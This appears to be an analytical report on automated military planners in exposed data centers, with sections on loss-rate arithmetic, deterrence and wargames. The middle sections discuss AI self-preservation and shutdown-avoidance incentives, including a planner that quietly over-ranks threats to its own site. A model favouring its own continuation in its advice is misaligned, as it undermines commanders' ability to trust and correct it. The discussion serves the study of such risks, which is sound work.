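Fallback planning can reverse the result. If staff could finish the slow plan at 70 percent of its value, they would still get 56 points after losing the planner. The slow plan is then worth 70 points even at a loss rate of 5 percent. The fast plan now scores lower at every loss rate, because its 50 points are fewer than the 56 the staff could get alone. But the planner has to estimate what its staff can do, and that estimate may be far too low if they have never worked without it.

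The example also assumes that the fast plan is available only now. If a commander could store it and launch it after losing the planner, waiting would yield either 80 or 50 and would never be worse than attacking immediately. The case for attacking early therefore depends on the fast plan going out of date, perhaps because the targets will move or the enemy will no longer be surprised.

### Errors in the loss rate

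Nobody can measure the loss rate in advance, and an error in it compounds because the formula applies the rate every day. If the true rate is 3 percent, the slow plan is worth 59. A planner that estimates 6 percent values the slow plan at 43 and recommends attacking now, which gives up 9 points. The error has a larger effect on longer plans. Over thirty days, raising the estimate from 3 to 6 percent lowers the planner's apparent chance of survival from 40 percent to 16 percent.

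A planner can wrongly favour early action when it uses a single average loss rate, even a reasonable one. Suppose analysts think the loss rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent. If they enter the average, 5 percent, the slow plan scores 48 and ranks below acting early. But the slow plan is worth 72 at the lower rate and 31 at the higher one, for an average of 52, so the planner should recommend waiting.

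A planner that took its loss rate from the October in which Yandex lost three sites in four days would greatly overstate the danger in a crisis that may never become a war. The plan can also change the rate, since an enemy under attack has more reason to hit the planner than one that is still negotiating. A planner that treats the rate as fixed therefore underestimates the risk of the fast plan.

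In a crisis, a sound comparison of plans would also include the value of continued peace, as Ellsberg's critical risk does. A planner that scores only military results leaves that value out, and may recommend the fast plan even when the risk of enemy attack is far below the government's own threshold for striking.

### Learning to prefer quick results

A planner can learn to prefer haste even if no one gives it a loss rate. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates the mechanism with a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its owners consider more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts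 the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is therefore 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors and sort.

The robot learns only that the more valuable job often ends without a reward. It has no goal of staying switched on. A planner trained on simulated wars in which it often lost power or its data links could learn to choose quick plans in the same way. Its operators might mistake this habit for good military judgment, because the plans would not mention the planner's survival.

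Orseau and Armstrong also describe a system that can either stay in a safe place, where nobody interrupts it and it earns 0.9 per step, or move to a place that pays 1 per step but where an interruption wipes out that step's reward. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the safe place is worth 1.8 and the better-paying place no more than 1.75. A system that correctly allows for interruptions therefore stays in the safe place indefinitely, although it would earn more in the other if nobody interrupted it there.

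### Would a planner protect itself?

The argument that an AI system might go further and defend itself is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced systems of any design would develop certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk that year, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it rates that outcome very low and will try to prevent it. Omohundro expected it to copy itself onto other machines and take resources for the same reason. Keeping itself running is an instrumental goal, one that helps it reach some other goal.

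Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by studying which behavior is best across all the goals a system might have. For example, a system might face a fork in a road where the left turn leads only to shutdown and the right turn leads to a choice of three other final states. If someone assigns four different rewards to these states at random, the highest reward is on the right three times out of four, so a system that wants the highest reward will usually turn right.

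The proof swaps rewards between a smaller and a larger group of final states. Every set of rewards that makes the smaller group the better choice becomes, after the swap, a set that makes the larger group better. At least half of the possible arrangements therefore favor the larger group. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most possible rewards therefore make it best to stay alive, even if they are nothing like the game's actual score.

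The theorem about shutdown applies to systems that optimally maximize their long-run average reward in a finite model. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many other ways of making decisions.

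How far ahead the system looks makes a large difference. If it counts only the reward from the next step, and no state is more likely than another to carry a high reward, then both choices are equally likely to be best. A planner that ranks options for tonight's missions is closer to this case than to a system that counts rewards over an endless future. Turner and colleagues also point out that designers do not assign goals at random.

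The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that much less follows from the general argument than its supporters think. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds that randomly chosen desires make certain choices more likely but don't guarantee them. He accepts some bias toward preserving one's desires and toward choices that leave more choices later. *The Veto Variable* defends the idea of convergence on common goals but concedes that the strength of the effect is an open question. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Gallow holds that showing AI systems will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what those systems are like and what they want. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) holds that objections like his change what the evidence has to show but don't remove the safety concern.

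*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the empirical argument about current models needs substantially more evidence before it can support a prediction that AI systems will be catastrophically difficult to shut down.

Gallow's demand for specifics is reasonable for a military planner, and the most important specific is how the designers score the planner. Suppose they score it on the outcome of the war, regardless of who does the planning. If staff finish the slow plan at 70 percent of its value, the planner counts the full 56 points and recommends waiting. Now suppose they score it only on the results of plans it produced and revised itself. The staff's 56 points no longer count, the slow plan falls back to 48 at a loss rate of 5 percent, and the planner recommends attacking now. The second scoring rule gives the planner a reason to keep itself in charge, even though the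 war and the danger are the same in both cases.

Officers could test for this by telling the planner that an equally good replacement is ready at another site. A planner that only forecasts how its loss would affect the war should then stop recommending haste, because the outcome no longer depends on its survival. If it still recommends attacking before the enemy can reach the planner's data center, its goal probably depends on its continuing to run. The test isn't conclusive, because the planner may not treat the replacement as certain to exist or work.

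A planner that only writes recommendations can't copy itself to another machine, but it could recommend too many air defenses for its own site or rank the missiles that threaten it too high on the target list. Officers would find such a bias hard to detect, because protecting the planner often makes military sense.

### Making a system indifferent to interruption

Several researchers have tried to design systems that don't resist being switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the requirements for such a design: people must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither prevent nor cause the shutdown, and it must do its job well the rest of the time.

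Orseau and Armstrong approach the problem through learning. The warehouse robot treats the human's intervention as part of the task. In their design, an interruption instead temporarily changes the robot's behavior, as if the robot had chosen to come inside, and the learning method has to keep these forced actions from affecting what the robot learns about the task. After many interruptions, the robot should still act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

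Some existing learning methods are already indifferent to interruption. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates what an action is worth by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced action doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually follows, even if it was forced, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. A simple change to Sarsa fixes this. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the system can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often. Neither is possible in a war, so a planner would have to learn this indifference in simulation.

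Their design covers interruptions that the designers specify, such as a signed message from an operator, but not necessarily an enemy missile. A planner could therefore accept its own officers' off switch and still recommend an early attack because the enemy might destroy its data center. To remove that pressure, its designers would have to make it ignore the chance of enemy attack as well.

A planner that ignores the possibility of its own loss won't rush, but it won't prepare for the loss either. In the two-plan example, suppose the true loss rate is 5 percent and the planner can give up 5 points to prepare its staff to take over. The staff can then finish the slow plan at 70 percent of its value, but without preparation they can't finish it at all.

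| How the planner treats its own loss | What it recommends | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the loss | The slow plan, with no preparation | 48 |
| It counts the loss but can't prepare the staff | The fast plan | 50 |
| It counts the loss and can prepare the staff | The slow plan, with the staff ready to take over | 65 |

The planner that ignores its own loss values the slow plan at 80, so it does not give up 5 points for a handover. It waits, but its staff cannot take over if the enemy destroys it. The planner in the last row also waits, and does much better because it accounts for this danger. A force that can fall back on its staff therefore does better by telling the planner the truth.

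Designers could also have the planner consider its own possible loss when it decides what to store and whom to prepare, but ignore it when deciding the date of an attack. This would keep the planner from rushing while still letting it write handover plans. But it would give bad advice in some cases. If the planner will almost certainly be gone tomorrow and nobody can take over, the slow plan is worse, and the commander needs to know that.

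### Leaving the decision to the commander

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a different design in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot is supposed to do what a human wants but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether it should act.

Suppose a planner estimates that an early attack is equally likely to be worth 40 points to its commander or to do 60 points of harm, depending on how much the commander values peace. Attacking without asking is worth −10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the commander knows which case is true and refuses the harmful attack, asking is worth 20 on average. The planner leaves the decision to the commander because the commander has information it lacks.

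The arrangement weakens if the planner is certain and the commander makes mistakes. A planner that is sure the attack is worth 40 expects only 36 if it asks a commander who wrongly refuses one good attack in ten. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a general version of this. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is perfectly rational, but it will if the human's rationality is limited and the robot has no uncertainty.

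This kind of uncertainty protects the commander's authority, but the commander still needs good advice. A planner that always asks for approval before acting can still report, correctly or not, that each day of delay carries a 5 percent chance of losing the planner itself. The commander may then approve an attack based on an estimate that nobody can check.

### What the planner is told to achieve

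How much delay lowers a plan's score also depends on the war aim that officers give the planner. Suppose two planners have the same information about their own exposure, and there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy will accept reasonable terms within ten days if nobody attacks. A planner told to win the war may give a settlement no points. At a loss rate of 5 percent, it then scores the slow plan at 34, which is 70 percent of 48, and recommends the fast plan. A planner told to end the war on acceptable terms might give the settlement 80 points, which raises the slow plan's score to 58, and it recommends waiting.

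The second instruction doesn't always favor waiting. If fighting is already going on and each day does 3 points of harm in lives and damage, ten more days could do 30, and the planner may recommend a quick blow to force the enemy to negotiate. Whether that makes sense depends on whom the blow would kill. Carter objected to attacking the Soviet leadership because nobody would be left to negotiate. That objection should matter a great deal if the planner needs a settlement, but very little if it only needs a victory.

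In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, the RAND analyst Paul Davis (1989) showed how strongly aims can affect a decision to strike. He wrote illustrative rules for two kinds of national leader in a superpower war. One is a mainstream leader who isn't yet desperate and cares mainly about being able to retaliate. If going first does almost nothing for national survival, this leader never does so, and at most prepares to launch under attack. The other cares about the military balance after the exchange. In the same situation, he strikes first if he thinks an enemy attack is likely and going first has high military value.

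Davis also noted that aims depend on a person's job. The crew of a missile submarine may see their task as guaranteed retaliation and give little thought to limiting damage or ending the war. He expected leaders' aims to change as a crisis deepened, sometimes from deterrence to survival and then to destroying the enemy. An automated planner keeps the aim in its instructions until someone changes it. If a government set out to win but by the fifth day wants only a ceasefire, a planner that nobody has updated will still treat a likely settlement as a reason to hurry.

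### Human fatalism

Human leaders may decide to strike first through very different reasoning. Davis invented nine short scenarios in which someone launches a large nuclear attack, compared them with psychological research on faulty decisions, and sorted the reasoning that led to each attack. Most of the conclusions that led to a strike involved desperation and fatalism more than calculation. Leaders felt forced to act because they thought total war was inevitable, or because a tiny chance of survival seemed better than none. Davis's work was a think piece, and he acknowledged that nobody could validate such models against real nuclear decisions. He also left out cases in which computers controlled the weapons.

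One of his scenarios closely resembles the loss of a planner. A leader aboard an airborne command post has ordered his forces to launch as soon as they detect an attack. Communications keep failing, partly because the enemy is using nuclear weapons against satellites. Commanders begin to doubt that the order will get through, so they strike first to make sure the strike happens. The leader doesn't expect to win or even survive. A planner that compared expected results might reject this attack, since it gains nothing except revenge.

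Davis thought desperation would change which estimates leaders paid attention to. In calmer circumstances, a mainstream leader looks at the worst case for surviving a nuclear war and concludes that striking first is pointless, but in desperate circumstances the same leader gives weight to the best case and seizes on the chance that a strike might work. People under stress also tend to ignore unlikely events, exaggerate the merits of the option they are leaning toward, and assume that the opponent is purely malicious.

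An automated planner doesn't get tired or frightened, so it should be less prone to sudden changes of this kind. But a planner built on a language model has learned from human writing, which contains plenty of fatalism. Simulated crises are one way to test whether that affects its advice.

A commander may still reject a steady planner's advice. At a loss rate of 1 percent, the planner would correctly value the slow plan at 72 and recommend waiting. A desperate commander might notice only that the slow plan yields nothing if the planner fails, while the fast plan yields 50 for certain, and attack anyway. Davis hoped that staffs could prepare information to counter such ideas as they arose. Here, the most useful information would be that the planner has a 90 percent chance of lasting the full ten days. If it did fail, the commander would need to know how soon it could be running again. Davis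 judged that going first would have little value if command could be restored within "hours, not weeks".

Davis said no when asked whether his own models should tell leaders what to do during a crisis. He thought leaders and their staffs should use the models beforehand, in studies and war games, to improve their judgment, and then make the decision by talking to one another in person.

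## How a rival sees the same infrastructure

A rival that wants to slow an air force can attack the aircraft one at a time, or it can attack the data center that plans their missions and weaken all of them at once. It gains most by attacking the data center early. Suppose, as before, that a force makes 170 fewer strikes a day without its automated planner. If the rival disables the planner for good at the start of a thirty-day war, the force makes 5,100 fewer strikes. If the rival waits until the start of day 21, the force makes only 1,700 fewer.

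A rival may not need to destroy data centers if it can cut the links to them. In *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, Kaluderovic (2026) imagines a Ukrainian commander launching 800 air and ground drones that rely on cloud computing abroad. After eighteen minutes, Russian jammers cut the connection. Ukrainian sensors detect the Russian guns moving, but nobody can redirect the drones, which keep attacking positions the guns have left. Kaluderovic counts about 58 data centers in Ukraine and 251 in Russia. Ukraine's use of foreign clouds protects its data from missiles but makes the links a more attractive target, especially since Russia can jam them without attacking the countries that host the servers.

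During the Cold War, each side kept lists of the other's airfields, missile silos and aircraft. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) think it plausible that armed forces will target data centers in the same way. They point to Iran's threat in spring 2026 to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates. They also suggest that a rival could go after the water, electricity and skilled workers that AI needs, or stir up local opposition to new sites. Most of these methods would work too slowly to matter in a crisis.

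### What Chinese military texts advise

Chinese military writers have discussed this kind of attack for decades. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study of their work, *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, explains that they see modern war as a contest between two networks of linked forces, in which one side can win by paralyzing the other's network. Engstrom found that they recommend attacking the enemy's flow of information, its essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, the structure that connects these functions, and the timing of its operations. Destroying an automated planner could disrupt all four at once.

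*Entering the Dragon's Lair* (2007), a RAND study by Roger Cliff and colleagues, found that Chinese doctrinal writings also repeatedly advise seizing the initiative at the outset, achieving surprise and, where possible, striking preemptively. A weaker force probably loses its best chance if it lets U.S. forces assemble undisturbed.

This advice is hard to reconcile with China's official policy of striking only after the enemy has struck. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science published in English in 2005, resolves the conflict by distinguishing a political first shot from a military one. If separatists or a foreign power have challenged China's sovereignty, the textbook counts that as the enemy's first shot, and China may then fire first on the battlefield.

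Outsiders can't tell how closely Chinese war plans follow these textbooks. American practice is similar. The 1991 air campaign against Iraq, which Chinese writers studied closely, opened with attacks on command and communications. The textbooks deal mainly with what to attack once China has decided to fight, and they don't show that an exposed American automated planner would make China more willing to fight. In terms of Ellsberg's formula, they give an American official reason to expect a heavier loss if China attacks, but little reason to think an attack is more likely.

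### A city or a bomber base?

Cold War theorists thought exposed cities made deterrence more stable and exposed military forces made it less stable. A government that destroyed its enemy's cities would lose its own, because the enemy could still launch his missiles, but destroying his bombers on the ground protected the attacker. Schelling concluded that a weapon that can hurt people but can't damage the enemy's striking force is defensive, because its owner has no reason to use it first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses, which left their cities exposed.

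To a rival, a data center that handles payments and hospital records is like a city. Destroying it hurts people without making the attacker safer, and the threat to destroy it is useful only while it stands. A data center that plans air operations is more like a bomber base, because destroying it on the first night of a war reduces the attacks that follow. A data center that only trains new models is closer to an arms factory. A rival might attack it to avoid facing a stronger enemy next year, but would have no reason to hurry in a crisis.

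One site may run both a military planner and civilian services, and an attacker who destroys it can't spare the civilian part. Civilian customers make an attack less attractive, but they don't remove the military reason for it. Suppose that in a war already under way, the attacker would gain 20 points by destroying the planner and lose 15 to retaliation for the harm to civilians. Striking would gain him 5 points overall. If the site served only civilians, he would lose 15 points by striking, so he would leave it alone.

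A commercial data center that hosts a military planner may lose its legal protection. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes in a study of language models' military decisions, treats an object with both civilian and military uses as either a military objective or not. A data center can become a lawful target if it effectively contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians and consider feasible alternatives. A government that moves its planner into a commercial site may therefore expose the site's other customers to attack without making the planner much safer.

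The comparison with bombers breaks down if the enemy can retaliate without the planner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, D the damage if it fails, I the cost of attacking and V the value of success. The attack breaks even when

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 5 and D is 100. If the strike has a 10 percent chance of preventing retaliation, success must be worth 950 for the attack to be worthwhile. If destroying the enemy's planner as well raises that chance to 20 percent, the threshold falls to 425. But if the enemy would retaliate from submarines whose crews already have their orders, destroying the planner leaves the chance at 10 percent and the threshold at 950. Leaving a data center exposed is therefore as dangerous as leaving a bomber base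 exposed only if retaliation depends on the data center.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and then Scale AI head Alexandr Wang proposed using the vulnerability of data centers to keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect major powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to build such a system, because its sole owner might be able to disarm everyone else. Knowing this, each government would hesitate to start. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

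Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that states would warn each other which projects they would sabotage, and would agree on a ladder of increasingly severe measures. They would let each other verify what their data centers were doing, and avoid protecting them so heavily that they seemed to be preparing for a dash to superintelligence. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible steps including cyberattacks, tampering with models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centers. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

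Analysts at RAND doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats objections he had published with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because progress toward superintelligence has no obvious threshold, and a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack. The three also argued that a state would lose about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

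Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it can push the rival toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. The drone strikes on Yandex support their view that a large data center is easy to hit. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and Yandex recovered most of its customers' data within weeks. A campaign to hold back a national AI program would need to strike many sites repeatedly, and by then it would be hard to distinguish from a war.

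David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds, noting that American generals have left unclear which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response and that no enemy seems eager to test them. Vague thresholds work when a government can easily stay well clear of the line, but one that runs large data centers every day can't know which of them a frightened rival will think cross it.

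*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives examples of how such a mistake could happen. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold worries about a spiral like Schelling's, in which each government fears it will be attacked if it seems close to success.

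Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their own proposal. They are right that the danger exists even without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the risks of any race to build AI that matches the best humans in every field, especially if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. But a proposal that makes sabotage a normal instrument of policy also has to make sabotage safer, and that depends on inspections the rivals haven't agreed to.

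Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War stable. Each side then knew it couldn't destroy the other's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on each being able to destroy the other's project first. Hendrycks and Khoja say they offered the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid, and their scheme relies on preemption and needs no secure second strike. This answer is consistent, but the pressure to act before a rival finishes or protects its project remains. Mazarr would have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programs and make their own infrastructure harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of racing or restricting progress.

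### When the same site also plans the war

The MAIM proposal concerns the development of more powerful AI. Running a wartime planner that has already been built is not an intelligence recursion, so it shouldn't trigger sabotage. But if the planner shares a site with a large training project, the site must stay vulnerable to attack for MAIM to work, even though crisis stability depends on protecting it.

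An attack meant to stop the training at a shared site would stop the planning too. In a quiet year the victim might believe that its rival feared only the new model, but in a crisis, when its headquarters has just lost the ability to revise its plans, it would more likely conclude that the war had started. MAIM's escalation ladder is supposed to let states apply pressure in small steps, but at a shared site a small step against the training project may be a large one against the armed forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggested building data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill few civilians. That makes sense for a training site, but it also removes a deterrent that might protect a planner.

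Planning could even set off the sabotage. Clancy and Naugle assume in their model that training servers operate at 80 percent and inference servers at 40 percent. A rival watching a site's power and heat might take a rise from 40 to 80 percent as a sign of a new training run. But wartime planning can raise demand steeply, as it did for Maven during the Iran campaign, so a defensive mobilization could look much the same from outside.

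A state might put its automated planner next to its training cluster, hoping that fear of war would deter rivals from sabotaging either. That could work in peacetime, but once war seemed likely, a rival would have reason to destroy the site both to disable the planner and to halt training.

### Spying that looks like an attack

The physicist James Acton studied a similar problem with satellites in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Some American satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and others carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy fighting a conventional war might attack these satellites only to help its own conventional missiles get through. American leaders might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Even if they understood its purpose, they might escalate under use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because they feared losing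 the systems they would need to limit the damage of a nuclear war.

The people who order such an attack may not expect this reaction. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) that Chinese strategists thought a conventional war with the United States was unlikely to become nuclear.

Something similar could happen with an attack on a commercial cloud site. The attacker may want only to disrupt banking and not know that a military planner runs there. But the attack looks like a well-informed opening blow to the headquarters that loses its planner. Iran probably had no way of knowing which customers used the Amazon sites it struck in the Gulf. The planner's owner can't easily prevent such a mistake, since warning the enemy away from a site would reveal the planner's location.

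Espionage causes similar confusion, because copying a planner's war plans takes much the same access as deleting them. The intruders in the US Air Force's Cloud One reached the software that manages the whole platform, access that might have served either purpose. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* describes network reconnaissance and network attack as so close technically that one can quickly become the other.

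How much a break-in should alarm leaders depends on how often rivals break in when no attack is coming. Suppose leaders think an attack is 10 percent likely and then find spying software in the planner's network. If such software is present 95 percent of the time before an attack and 80 percent of the time otherwise, their estimate should rise only to about 12 percent. Suppose they instead find code that can shut down the cooling. If rivals plant such code in 60 percent of cases before an attack and 10 percent otherwise, the estimate should rise to 40 percent. But if rivals plant it in 50 percent of cases when no attack is coming, the estimate should again rise only to about 12 percent.

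Some evidence suggests that rivals plant such access long in advance. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had positioned itself in critical infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or war. It had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Finding this kind of access in a planner's network would therefore be weak evidence that an attack was days away, though leaders who found it during a crisis might not see it that way.

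An undetected intrusion creates the opposite danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a government might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, and the victim would be too confident to back down.

Acton's argument applies only partly to automated planners. The satellites he studied are few, take years to replace and support a nuclear deterrent, so losing them may seem to threaten a country's survival. A government can copy a planner and run it elsewhere, and if it loses one that directs only conventional operations, it still controls its nuclear forces. The risk would be much closer to the one Acton describes if the same data center also processed missile warnings or carried nuclear orders. Commercial clouds are worse than military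 satellites in one respect, because an attacker may not know that the military uses them.

### Why an attacker might spare the planner

A rival who can destroy a planner may still prefer to leave it running, because he will eventually want the enemy to stop fighting. Carter objected to attacking the Soviet leadership for the same reason. Even an intact government can struggle to stop its forces. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced the decision by radio, but Tokyo also sent imperial princes to commanders in Manchuria, China and Southeast Asia to make sure they obeyed.

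Destroying a planner does less damage to control than killing the leaders would, because surviving leaders can still telephone their generals. But they may also rely on the system that runs the planner to track their units and to see whether the enemy has stopped shooting. Without it, they may be unable to confirm that a ceasefire is holding, and may assume it has failed. Kaluderovic's drones show a more direct problem. If machines keep following their last instructions after losing contact, they could go on attacking after both governments have agreed to stop.

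Suppose again that destroying the planner is worth 20 points to the attacker, but that it also raises the chance of the enemy losing control of his forces from 5 to 12 percent. If the attacker would lose 200 points in uncontrolled fighting, the added risk is an expected loss of 14, and destroying the planner is still worthwhile. If the enemy has nuclear weapons and the attacker would lose 1,000, the added risk is an expected loss of 70, which outweighs the gain of 20. This reason for restraint is strongest against an enemy whose planner also helps him control nuclear weapons. It is weak against an enemy whose forces can do little harm on their own, or for an attacker who expects to win before he has to negotiate.

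An attacker can sometimes get most of the military benefit of destroying an automated planner without doing permanent damage. If he jams the links to the planner during his opening attack, he can restore them when he wants to negotiate, which he couldn't do if he had destroyed the servers. But the enemy doesn't know that the outage is meant to be temporary, and has to decide what to do while it lasts.

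## What wargames and past wars show

Researchers can study how leaders might react to a threatened outage by putting people in an invented crisis. The experiment closest to the case of an exposed automated planner concerns nuclear command. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, told some players that an enemy could cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The threat made players more cautious about using those weapons, but they became more aggressive when they could do the same to the enemy.

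### A nuclear command open to hackers

The 580 players formed 115 teams at universities, military colleges and a weapons laboratory, as well as online. About seven in ten were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country facing an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

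Each team received one of four briefings, which differed only in whose nuclear command was open to cyberattack. The briefings described an attack in nearly the same words whichever side could launch it, saying that it would probably work but that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

| Whose command was open to cyberattack | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
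|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 28% | None |
| Only the team's own | 28% | None |
| Only the enemy's | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides' | 38% | 11% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of those teams could attack the enemy's command. These numbers are small. If the teams were spread evenly, about 29 received each briefing, and 21 percent of 29 is about six teams.

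When only their own side's command was vulnerable to cyberattack, 60 percent of players in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said this made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted they could launch at all. No team's written plan gave fear of a cyberattack as its reason for a nuclear strike.

Many exposed teams instead gave the authority to launch nuclear weapons to lower-ranking commanders, as Eisenhower had, or to machines. Schneider and colleagues don't report how many teams did this. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy either used its own or successfully attacked the command network. Under that order, a commander who mistook a computer failure for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war. The danger exposure created in the game was mainly one of accidents.

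Having a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's command had a much stronger effect. In the second crisis, 82 percent of the teams that had this weapon and were safe from such an attack themselves used it. Over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans. Forty-three teams planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on a cyberattack, often combined with air strikes or other attacks. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, saying that players trusted their own cyber weapon more than they feared the enemy's.

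The results contain one sign of use-it-or-lose-it pressure. In the first crisis, teams that could attack the enemy's command used their cyber weapon about half as often if their own command was also vulnerable. In the second crisis, these doubly placed teams used it slightly more often than teams whose command was safe, in 92 percent of cases. One of them wrote that it had to assume its command was already compromised, so it would attack the enemy's to buy time. Mutual vulnerability restrained these teams in the first crisis, but not once a nuclear attack seemed close. Steinbruner had expected governments to change their behavior in much the same way.

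An army that loses its automated planner can still fire its weapons, so it may not be as cautious as players who doubted that their weapons would work. The game also can't show whether exposure would lead a country to start a conventional war, because the neighbor had already invaded when most teams ordered air strikes. And the briefings didn't vary in how centralized the command network was. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized command or information-processing nodes make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. An automated planner that runs at a single site is one such node.

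### Three preemptive wars out of 67

The political scientist Dan Reiter counted how often fear of an imminent attack has led to war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he called a war preemptive only if that fear was its main cause, since a government may also strike first simply to conquer territory. Of 67 wars between states since 1816, he counted three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's war with its neighbors in June 1967. He argued that the political harm of attacking first, such as the loss of foreign support, often outweighs the military advantage.

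Reiter's count is good evidence that exposed forces don't usually cause wars. States have had vulnerable airfields for about a century and have gone through many crises without attacking each other's. But three in 67 is the share of wars that were preemptive, and a government with an exposed planner needs to know the risk per crisis. Suppose only ten crises since 1816 had given either side a chance to cripple the other in one blow, and one of them had led to a preemptive war. The risk in such a crisis would be 10 percent, even though that war would make up only 1.5 percent of Reiter's list.

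The count also depends on identifying each war's main cause. If Fearon is right that a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, the wars it helps to cause will be recorded as wars over territory or regime change. The count excludes preventive wars too, although an exposed planner could help to cause one. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined how often states fight either kind, because international law rests partly on what states customarily do.

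Governments have also worked hard to make preemption unattractive, for example by putting missiles in submarines. Preemptive wars may be rare partly because these precautions worked, and few data centers have comparable protection.

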